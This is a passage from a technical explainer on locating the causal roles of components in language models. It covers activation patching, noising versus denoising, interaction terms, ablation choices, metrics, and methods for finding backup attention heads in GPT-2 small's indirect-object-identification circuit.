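# Identifying the Causal Role of Redundant and Information-Routing Components in Language Models

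## What it means to locate a responsible component

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the network computes those scores. Researchers in this field often pick one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the network responsible for it. To find them, they alter the numbers inside the model at one place while it processes a prompt and record how the output changes.

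Any part that researchers can change separately in this way counts as a component. The experiment measures an effect size, which is how much the output changed, but researchers usually want to know the component's causal role, which is what it does to produce the behaviour. In their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) warn that finding influential components is not the same as understanding a mechanism. Effect size is most likely to be a poor guide to causal role when a component has a backup elsewhere in the model, or when it only selects or passes on information from elsewhere.

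### Heads, MLPs and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the examples here come from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model. Its vectors are 768 numbers long, and each of its twelve layers holds twelve attention heads and then an MLP, a small feed-forward network. Researchers number layers and heads from zero and write head 9 of layer 9 as L9H9.

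*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in the terms circuit researchers still use. Each component reads the vector at a token's position, computes something from it, and adds the result to the vector rather than replacing it. So at any depth the vector equals the original token embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix to produce one score, or logit, per vocabulary token.

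Because contributions add, an experimenter can replace one term of the sum without directly changing the others. But every later component reads from the sum, so a single replacement can also change what all of them write. Most of the difficulty in interpreting these experiments comes from these indirect effects.

An MLP works on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, and they do it in steps that separate cleanly:

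- At each position *j* the head computes a value vector from the residual stream, *v*ⱼ = *W*ᵥ*x*ⱼ.
- At the position *i* where it will write, it forms a weighted average of those vectors, *r*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ.
- It multiplies the average by an output matrix *W*ₒ and adds the result to the stream at *i*.

To compute the weights *A*ᵢⱼ, known as the attention pattern, the head takes the dot product of a query vector from position *i* with a key vector from each position *j* up to *i*. Larger dot products give larger weights, and when *A*ᵢⱼ is large, the head "attends" from *i* to *j*. Queries and keys therefore determine where the head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it then writes. So an earlier component can change a head's output completely without supplying any of the content, by changing the query so that the head copies from a different word.

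### One patch from start to finish

GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to predict which of two names is not repeated as the giver. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

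Activation patching replaces a component's activation in one run of the model with its activation from another run. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a public notebook for the TransformerLens software library, provides a pair of prompts for this. The clean prompt is the sentence above. The corrupted prompt changes one word, so that *Mary* gave the bag and the right answer becomes "John". The Mary logit minus the John logit is 3.337 on the clean prompt and −3.202 on the corrupted one. This makes Mary about 28 times as probable as John on the clean prompt, and John about 25 times as probable as Mary on the corrupted one.

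Patching head L9H9 then goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache its activations.
2. Start a run on the corrupted prompt. Up to layer nine it is an ordinary corrupted run.
3. At layer nine, throw away the output that L9H9 has just computed and insert the cached clean one. The other eleven heads of the layer keep their corrupted outputs.
4. Let the run continue, so that every later component recomputes from the altered residual stream.
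5. Take the Mary-minus-John logit difference at the last word.

Suppose the patched output is −1.24 (an invented figure). The patch has then moved the output by 1.96 of the 6.54 between the two unpatched runs, which gives a normalised score of 0.30. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it alone restored the clean answer. The notebook repeats the procedure for all 144 heads, averaging over eight prompts, and only a few heads change the score noticeably.

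Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, as here, is called denoising. The reverse is called noising, and the two can give very different numbers for the same head.

What a patch can detect depends on how the two prompts differ. Both prompts are in English, mention John and Mary, and call for a name at the end. A head that tracks any of these shared features has much the same activation in both runs, so swapping it changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat this selectivity as patching's main advantage over ablation, which replaces an activation with zero, an average or an unrelated value. Their example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If ablating a component makes the answer wrong, the component may have been tracking the landmark, the language of the text, or the fact that the sentence states a location. Patching in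 activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest the same.

Some ablations are more selective than others. Wang and colleagues found that setting attention heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head outputs but preserves the information that it outputs a name, which is common to all the sentences.

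Mueller and colleagues give one formula that covers interventions of both sorts. The indirect effect of a component *V* on a measure *m*, given a prompt *x*, is

*m*(*V* = *v* | *x*) − *m*(do(*V* = *v*′) | *x*),

where *v* is the component's ordinary value on that prompt, *v*′ is the value the experimenter forces on it, and "do" marks the forcing. The replacement can come from another prompt, from an average or from a constant, and the choice strongly affects which components turn out to matter.

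### The IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues assigned 26 of GPT-2 small's heads to seven groups. Together the groups carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In terms of the clean sentence above, and roughly in the order in which information flows:

- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it.
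- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and write a signal that the name has occurred before and where.
- Induction heads, which in general continue repeated sequences, also act at the second "John"; they use what the previous-token heads wrote to produce much the same signal.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for the sentence's subject) act at the final "to", read that signal from the second "John", and write it where it changes the name movers' queries, steering their attention away from John.
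- Name mover heads, also at the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.
- Negative name mover heads attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Backup name mover heads do not normally copy the name to the output, but do so after researchers knock out the name movers.

The evidence for these labels goes beyond effect sizes. To check that name movers copy, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through a head's value and output matrices, and counted how often the same name appeared among the top five tokens. It did so over 95% of the time for each of the three name movers and under 20% of the time for an average head. The account is incomplete because it covers only attention heads, and the model fails at the task when all the MLPs after the first are removed. Vaidvanathan,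 Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, still regard the account as the nearest thing to ground truth for a realistic language model, which is why researchers keep using it to test new methods.

### Two arrangements that mislead

Suppose that a behaviour depends on components wired in one of these two ways:

```
Parallel:   input → A → output
            input → B → output       (either route is enough)

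Chain:      input → source → messenger → output
```

In the parallel arrangement, either A or B is enough to produce the output, so removing just one of them changes nothing. Each therefore has a measured effect of zero, the same as a component that plays no part in the behaviour, and only removing both reveals that either mattered. The measured effect is the same whether B was active all along or became active only when A failed.

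GPT-2 small comes close to this. In the TransformerLens notebook, head L9H9 directly contributes 2.99 of the average logit difference of 3.55, so setting its output at the last word to zero should leave about 0.57, but it leaves 2.92. Later heads change their outputs and compensate for most of the loss, which is called self-repair. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Patching has the same problem. Over 1,000 prompt pairs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that inserting L9H9's clean output into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than for any other head. Inserting its corrupted output into the clean run lowered the difference by 0.294, which ranked the head twelfth.

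In the chain, by contrast, too many components have a large effect. Corrupting the source makes the messenger pass on a corrupted signal, and corrupting the messenger sends the output the same wrong signal even though the source is intact. If the messenger is the only path to the output, the two effects are equal, so they do not show which component computed the answer. Restoring activations does not help either. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a clean activation from a late layer was computed from clean versions of everything before it, so patching it in also restores the results of the earlier components' work.

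The John and Mary prompts are the simplest example of this. They differ only in the third name, just before "gave". In the early layers, patching the whole residual stream at that position restores nearly all of the clean answer. In the late layers, patching restores about as much only at the final "to", because heads in layers seven and eight have by then moved the information there.

Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in the outputs of the circuit's duplicate-token and induction heads, and the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. The two stages have similar effect sizes, but on Wang and colleagues' account they play different roles. The duplicate-token and induction heads are supplying components because they produce the signal, and the S-inhibition heads are routing components because they carry it to where the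 name movers can use it. The S-inhibition heads can switch the model's answer from John to Mary, even though they carry information about John.

A component can be redundant and also route information. Head L9H9 copies "Mary" from its position in the prompt, and other heads can compensate if L9H9 is removed. Ablating it therefore gives the false impression that it is nearly dispensable, while denoising it wrongly suggests that the model works out the answer there.

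Both cases reflect a limit on what changing one component at a time can establish. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask whether a head that moves the logit difference by 0.5 when patched would still do so after an upstream head changed. Circuit explanations tend to assume that it would, but an explanation can fit every single-component measurement and still mispredict what happens when two components change together. The assumption can hold, though they had to intervene on two heads to find a case where it did. When they changed an S-inhibition head and kept the downstream name mover's output fixed, the name mover's effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run.

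### What a wrong role costs

Someone who wants to edit a model needs to know where to make the change. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) divides the components that recall a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, into lookup components, which add the attribute to the residual stream, and extraction components, which read it out into the answer. When the researchers used causal tracing (a form of patching) or attribution patching (a fast approximation to it) to choose what to edit, the edits altered a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights. They argue that this makes edits and unlearning less robust. Their argument fits the chain above, where editing a component that only passes the fact along leaves the fact in the stream, and another prompt may still retrieve it by another route. Their measure is approximate and relies on their own identification of the lookup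 components.

More careful localisation does not always show where edits will work best. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared where recall happens with where edits work best, in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the two profiles matched almost perfectly across layers (a correlation of .98). In Dream, the correlation was .33, because edits kept working well in layers beyond those where the localisation scores had fallen off. Three different localisation methods agreed closely with one another on both models, so faulty measurement is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Testing candidate sites directly is the practical course for someone who only wants an edit that works. Mueller and colleagues likewise treat localisation for editing as a separate goal from explanation, and judge it mainly by success on the downstream task.

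An auditor has less room for that pragmatism, because the auditor needs to know what role the component plays. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that circuit discovery, attribution and the evaluation of unlearning all infer a component's contribution from ablations. It adds that later components adjust when one is removed, so an ablation can both underestimate the component's contribution and misattribute its effects. If an auditor ablates a head suspected of driving an unwanted behaviour and rules it out because the behaviour persists, the auditor may have ruled out the main cause.

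Chains also make auditing harder. Mueller and colleagues describe a model that refuses a request. It may have represented the request as toxic, or it may have responded to a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The first mechanism is much more likely to generalise safely. A late head that only passes on a signal to refuse would have a large effect in either case, so the auditor would have to trace the inputs to that head to learn which mechanism the model used.

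## Choosing the intervention and knowing what it measures

Patching a component requires choosing which run to patch into, what to replace the original activation with, and how to score the output. The first choice matters most because it determines what the experiment tests. Noising patches into the clean run and tests whether the model needs the component's clean activation to keep giving the right answer. Denoising patches into the corrupted run and tests whether that activation is enough to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these as tests of necessity and sufficiency, and a component can pass one and fail the other.

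### Three toy circuits

Take a model with two components, A and B, that each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The final output depends only on these two numbers, so it is computed from (1, 1) in the clean run and (0, 0) in the corrupted run. Noising A gives (0, 1), and denoising A gives (1, 0). Heimersheim and Nanda work through the first two of these circuits, and the third is a useful comparison:

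- OR: the output is 1 if either component is 1. Noising A leaves the output at 1, an effect of 0. Denoising A raises it from 0 to 1, an effect of 1.
- AND: the output is 1 only if both are 1. Noising A lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1. Denoising A leaves it at 0, an effect of 0.
- Average: the output is (A + B)/2. Noising A lowers it from 1 to 0.5 and denoising A raises it from 0 to 0.5, so both effects are 0.5.

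In all three circuits, A and B are interchangeable, and corrupting both changes the output from 1 to 0. But noising alone fails to detect either component in the OR circuit (the parallel arrangement described earlier), and denoising alone fails to detect either in the AND circuit.

In a transformer, components that can substitute for one another behave roughly like an OR gate, and components that depend on one another roughly like an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present in its input. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Only denoising the neuron restores the answer, and denoising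 the head has no effect because the second word is still random.

Running both interventions therefore gives some information about how components combine. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this to sort edges, the connections between pairs of components. They label an edge AND if only noising detects it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. They tested the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing a second ADDER edge added substantially to the damage. The OR edges into a component came almost entirely from heads that Wang and colleagues had given the same function, while AND edges typically came from heads with different functions. The sorting works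 only if the noising and denoising searches keep about the same number of edges. If the noising search keeps many more, some ADDER edges are mislabeled AND.

### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact expression for the gap between the two interventions. Let *a* be the clean prompt, *a*′ the corrupted prompt, and *M*(*a*) the component's activation on the clean prompt. Write *Y*(*a*) for the output of an ordinary clean run, and *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) for the output of a clean run into which the experimenter has patched the component's corrupted activation. Noising then measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

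NIE = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))

PIE = *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves the interaction term (INT):

INT = *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) + *Y*(*a*′)

So NIE = PIE + INT. NIE and PIE both measure the effect of switching the same component between the same two activations, but the rest of the model processes the clean prompt in one case and the corrupted prompt in the other. INT is how much the component's effect changes between those two settings.

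| Circuit | Output after noising A | Output after denoising A | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A negative interaction means the component matters less when the rest of the model is in its clean state, as it would if another part could do the same job, while a positive interaction means it matters more, as it would if it depended on another part. The L9H9 scores given earlier, 0.294 for noising and 2.575 for denoising, imply an interaction of −2.281.

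The term "natural indirect effect" has two meanings. Pearl (2001) introduced it in *Direct and Indirect Effects* for the quantity called PIE here. His example is a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. To find the indirect effect, one withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken while on it, which corresponds to denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention in epidemiology that uses "natural" only for the effect measured with the treatment in place, which corresponds to noising.

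Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and for whom the drug works only alongside aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the entire benefit comes from the interaction between the two, as in the AND circuit.

### Why the rest of the model always matters

A transformer component is never the only route for an effect, as a mediator in a medical study might be, because the residual stream carries information around it. After a layer's attention step, the stream is *r* + *h*, where *h* is the output of one head and *r* is everything else: the stream as it entered the layer, plus the outputs of the other heads. Patching the head replaces *h* and leaves *r* as the current prompt produced it. The same is true of an MLP, where *r* is the stream the MLP reads from.

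Later layers normalise the sum, compute attention weights from it and pass it through nonlinear MLPs, so the effect of changing *h* generally depends on *r*. In an IOI prompt, for example, *r* might already contain the right name, or it might lack a signal that *h* needs to be useful.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove how large the interaction can get. Let *δ*ₘ be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, let *δ*ᵦ be the change in *r*, and let Ψ be the function that takes the stream at that point to the final score. Then

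INT = *δ*ₘᵀ *H̄* *δ*ᵦ, and |INT| ≤ ‖*δ*ₘ‖ · ‖*δ*ᵦ‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

Here ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which describes how sharply the function curves. *H̄* is the average of that matrix over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs, and the maximum is taken over the same region. The interaction is at most the distance the component moves, times the distance everything around it moves, times the maximum curvature in that region.

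The toy circuits reach this limit. For inputs between 0 and 1, one can write AND as *AB* and OR as *A* + *B* − *AB*. The second derivative with respect to *A* and *B* is 1 for AND and −1 for OR. Each input moves by 1, so the interactions are also 1 and −1. The average has no curvature, so it has no interaction.

The interaction is therefore zero if the change of prompt leaves either the component or everything around it unchanged. It is also zero if the two effects add, as they do whenever Ψ is affine (linear plus a constant) over the region. This is why it is mostly zero in small transformers compiled from hand-written programs, which researchers often use as test cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activations of six IOI heads in GPT-2 small from their clean to their corrupted values, and the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

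A small interaction is therefore weak evidence that a component works independently of the others. The two prompts may just have been very similar.

### How far the two rankings diverge

To see how much this matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by NIE and by PIE. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

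In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, it was 0.513. The correlation was much lower in some larger models, falling to 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

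The two IOI figures for GPT-2 small are the most informative because only the corrupted prompt differs between them; the model, heads and task are the same. Changing that prompt turned near agreement between the two measures into a fairly loose relationship. This effect also helps explain why interaction went largely unnoticed. An influential 2020 study of gender bias found that the two measures nearly agreed and assumed no interaction, but its prompt pairs differed by a single pronoun.

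### The corrupted prompt

Because patching detects only what differs between the prompts, choosing a corrupted prompt amounts to choosing what to look for. Heimersheim and Nanda list several options for an IOI sentence whose names run "John and Mary … John":

| Corrupted names | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, but not the sentence pattern | Where the model represents the names |
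| John and Mary … Mary | The right answer and its position | The value and position of the answer |
| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer, but not its position | The value of the answer only |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name is repeated | Detection of the repeated name |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and no name is repeated | All the components relevant to the task |

They recommend narrow changes for exploring, because these isolate what each component tracks, and broad changes for checking a finished circuit, because the circuit should account for everything that varies. Narrow changes also make noising less sensitive and denoising more sensitive. This usually helps, because noising tends to flag too many components and denoising too few.

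The choice of which tokens to corrupt can determine whether patching detects a major part of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, denoised every head in GPT-2 small and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They detected at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they corrupted the other two names instead.

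A researcher who has no suitable replacement word can instead add random noise to the original word's embedding. Zhang and Nanda found signs that this disrupts the model's normal operation. On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. Swapping names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise split the attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a normalised score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. Zhang and Nanda do not call the higher peak an illusion, but they recommend replacing words wherever possible.

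Choosing the closest pair of prompts also shrinks the interaction, but it hides some components. With swapped names, noising would leave all four of the IOI circuit's induction heads outside the top 26. These heads help detect the repeated name, and they show up clearly only when the corrupted prompt has no repetition.

### The replacement value

Instead of replacing an activation with one from a corrupted prompt, researchers can ablate it, mainly by setting it to zero or to its average over a reference set of prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into this average and the variation around it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation and so tests whether the model uses the prompt-specific information in the head's output.

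*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation. Zero ablation does suit questions about complete removal. *Thinking Sparks!* uses it for this purpose, partly because the versions of mean ablation that were practical to run barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Mean ablation is closer to normal operation, but the average may be a value that no prompt produces, so mean ablation has no corresponding PIE or INT. Resample ablation inserts the activation from another prompt, so it uses a value that the component really takes. It is the same as noising if that prompt is the matched corrupted one. Optimal ablation, which is less common, uses the constant that harms the model's predictions least.

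*Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts all these replacements on a single scale. For one direction in activation space, the clean activation is at +1, the corrupted one is at −1, and the point halfway between them is at 0. A replacement value *v* falls at

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ,

where *m* is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the corrupted activation minus the clean one. Suppose these are 5 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted prompt. Replacing the activation with zero gives *λ* = −4, which is two and a half times as far from the clean value as the corrupted activation is. Replacing it with an average of 4 gives exactly 0. But for another pair of prompts, with activations of 5 and 4.8, the same average gives −9. An experimenter who ablates with a fixed value is thus applying interventions of very different strengths to different prompts, usually without knowing it.

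Results can depend heavily on the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits for completing Python documentation by replacing everything outside them with activations from corrupted prompts. Under mean ablation, two of these circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, had an accuracy of 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation and in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, it reversed in two models. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and was not real specialisation.

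Rankings of individual heads also change with the replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablating one head at a time identifies the backup heads in the IOI circuit, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation. None of these scores is good, and their order may not hold for other tasks. A claim about a component's role should at least hold under a different replacement value, or include a reason why one value suits the question better.

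### The metric

The function Ψ includes the way the experimenter scores the output, so the metric alone can create an interaction. For example, if two components each add 2 to the logit difference, which is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on the clean one, then denoising or noising either component changes the logit difference by 2. If the metric is instead the probability of the right name, and only two names compete, denoising one component raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, an effect of 0.38, and noising one lowers it from 0.98 to 0.88, an effect of 0.10. The components look partly redundant under this metric, even though their contributions to the logit difference add.

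This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference. It is nearly linear in the residual stream, apart from the final normalisation, and it registers partial effects that leave the top answer unchanged. It also cancels out the effects of components that raise both names' logits equally, such as a head that increases the logits of names in general.

Another weakness of probability is that it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found that with swapped names, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a head that lowers this probability could score no worse than −0.03. The negative name mover L11H10 scored −0.022, too close to the average head's score to count as detected. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and both negative name movers were detectable from the logit difference but not from probability.

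The logit difference can also mislead. In the corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit, so a patch that merely damages the model may shrink that gap and look like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately exposes this. The logarithm of the right answer's probability can be used instead, but it stops rising once the model is confident. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distribution of possible next tokens, suits behaviours with no single wrong answer, although it also reflects changes unrelated to the task. Accuracy is better for checking a finished circuit than for finding its parts, since many components contribute without changing the answer on their own. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics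 disagree.

### Reporting the interaction

PIE contains no interaction, so using denoising alone avoids the distortion that the interaction can cause in noising scores, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that it introduces another error. In the IOI circuit, ranking by NIE places several backup heads far down the list. PIE scores are near zero for most of the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads, whose outputs matter only if later heads can use them. Accounting for every interaction would mean testing components in all combinations, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ possible subsets.

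They argue instead for reporting the interaction as a result in its own right. The argument comes from epidemiology, where Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, objected to treating such terms as a nuisance. One of their examples is the clownfish. All clownfish are born male, and one adult in a group becomes female. The group produces the female, and neither she nor the males can have offspring without the other, so the entire effect on offspring is interaction. An analysis that removed the interaction would show no contribution from the female.

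Their medical examples show how the distinction could be useful to a doctor. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and in their simplified account the inflammation can lead to cancer only while the reflux continues. Radiation damage to the gonads causes infertility even after the exposure has ended. The inflammation acts through interaction with the exposure, while the gonadal damage acts alone, so stopping the exposure once the damage is done helps only in the reflux case.

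Measuring NIE, PIE and INT in a language model takes only one more patched run per component than measuring NIE alone, because all components can share the same two unpatched runs. A large interaction indicates that the component's score depends on the prompt pair and on what the rest of the model is doing, and its sign narrows down the possible explanations.

A positive interaction does not show whether a component helps or hurts the model. The previous-token heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, although the previous-token heads help the model and the negative name movers lower the right answer's score. PIE distinguishes the two groups here, since it is close to zero for the previous-token heads and clearly negative for the negative name movers. The interaction also treats the rest of the model as a single block, so a negative interaction cannot identify which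 other component, if any, would take over. Finding that out requires intervening on more than one component at a time.

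## Searching for backups

Philosophers have long argued over cases in which a second cause would have produced the same effect if the first had not. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers have inherited this problem along with the theory of causation behind their experiments. In David Lewis's 1973 version of that theory, an event E causally depends on an event C if E happens when C does and would not have happened without C. Ablation and noising test the second condition.

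### Two rocks and a bottle

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit at the same instant, and either alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if either one of them had not thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither throw caused the breakage, which is hard to accept. Philosophers call this overdetermination. When two components in a network are redundant in this way, ablating either one leaves the other to produce the behaviour, so ablating them one at a time doesn't reveal the role of either.

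Now suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through where the bottle was. Suzy broke the bottle, though Billy would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. This is preemption, and Mueller counts backup heads as an example: while the name movers work, some mechanism keeps their backups from having an effect. Mueller says ordinary ablation finds the first cause but reveals the second only once the first is removed. That holds when the backup makes up for only part of the loss. A perfect backup would hide the first cause too, since the bottle breaks with or without Suzy. Head L9H9 has a partial backup, so removing it lowers the model's performance, but by much less than the head contributes.

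Two components can each be enough to produce an output even if they do different jobs. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms, another that detects political terms, and a third component that reads both and predicts the names of countries. If either neuron alone can push the third component close to its maximum, the other adds little. On a narrow set of prompts that always activates both, each neuron looks dispensable. More varied prompts would reveal the difference, so it is worth trying them before calling either neuron a backup.

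By 2024, researchers had found preemption in language models, but Mueller noted that nobody had shown true simultaneous overdetermination in a large one. When several components produce the same effect, their contributions usually add, and each still has a measurable effect of its own. It was therefore unclear how often intervening on one component at a time would miss a pair of causes entirely.

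One objection is that the puzzle depends on all-or-nothing events, such as a bottle breaking, whereas a component can shift the logit difference by any amount and so count as a partial cause. Lewis later redefined causation in terms of influence on how an effect occurs. Mueller replies that redundant components remain hard to find on a graded scale, because changing one at a time still produces only a small effect. Researchers also tend to keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, which turns the graded measurements back into yes-or-no answers.

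Mueller argues that models may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in reply to the more practical objection that missing a few components is acceptable if it keeps the search manageable. If some kinds are more redundant, the missing components are not a random sample, and the resulting picture of the model is biased.

Preemption is easier to search for than overdetermination, because researchers can remove the components they have already found and see which backups appear. With overdetermination, they may not have found any component to remove first.

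### Removing a known group and measuring again

Wang and colleagues first searched for heads that affect the logits directly. They used path patching, which replaces what a component sends along chosen routes and leaves its other routes unchanged, and found the three name movers. They then knocked out all three together and repeated the search on the altered model. Other heads now had a substantial direct effect, and they labelled eight of these backup name movers.

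*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured the same change with its own prompts. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the eight backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. The backups were therefore already somewhat active before the removal. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as their separate effects would predict.

For two components, the pairwise cross-interaction measures this kind of discrepancy. It is the change in one component's effect once the other has been ablated. Write *Y*(∅) for the output of the intact model on the clean prompt, *Y*(*A*) for the output with *A* ablated, and *Y*(*A*, *B*) for the output with both ablated. Then

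xINT(*A*, *B*) = [*Y*(*A*) − *Y*(*A*, *B*)] − [*Y*(∅) − *Y*(*B*)].

The first bracket is *B*'s effect with *A* removed, and the second is *B*'s effect with *A* intact. In the OR circuit from earlier, removing *B* changes nothing when *A* is intact but lowers the output by 1 when *A* is removed, so the cross-interaction is 1. It is −1 for the AND circuit and 0 for the average. The interaction term INT has the opposite signs because it subtracts in the other direction.

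A positive cross-interaction shows that two components can partly replace each other. It doesn't show which is the backup, because swapping *A* and *B* gives the same number. Identifying the backup requires knowing which component performs the function in the intact model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating a set of components equals the sum of the individual effects plus the cross-interactions of every pair, triple and larger group in the set. These extra terms can be large. In GPT-2 small, patching all 144 heads with activations from three-name sentences lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than patching only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit did.

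Once a researcher has chosen a group of heads to remove, the search takes little compute. With the three name movers removed, it needs one run to establish a new reference and one for each of the 141 remaining heads. Choosing the group is harder. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the researchers found the backup name movers only because they already had a hypothesis about what the name movers did, and so knew which heads to remove together.

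Testing every pair of heads would require no hypothesis, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs, and the search can still miss redundancy. If any one of three components is enough to produce the behaviour, removing any two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise cross-interaction among them is zero. Finding the redundancy would require testing all 487,344 triples.

If no head's effect grows after a knockout, no single remaining head has become much more important under that ablation and on those prompts. Two remaining heads could still be backups for each other.

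### Conditional co-ablation

A head may have a large effect after a knockout simply because it had one before. *Conditional Co-Ablation* corrects for this by measuring every candidate twice and ranking the candidates by how much their effects grow. The researcher supplies a primary set *S*, such as the three name movers, and the algorithm does the following:

1. Run the intact model on a set of prompts and record its logits, *z*(∅).
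2. Ablate each candidate *u* alone and record *z*(*u*).
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record *z*(*S*).
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record *z*(*S*, *u*).
5. Give each candidate the score

comp(*u*) = *E*[*z*(*S*) − *z*(*S*, *u*)] − *E*[*z*(∅) − *z*(*u*)].

The function *E* turns a change in all the logits into one number. For a change *v*, it takes the average over prompts of

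Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²,

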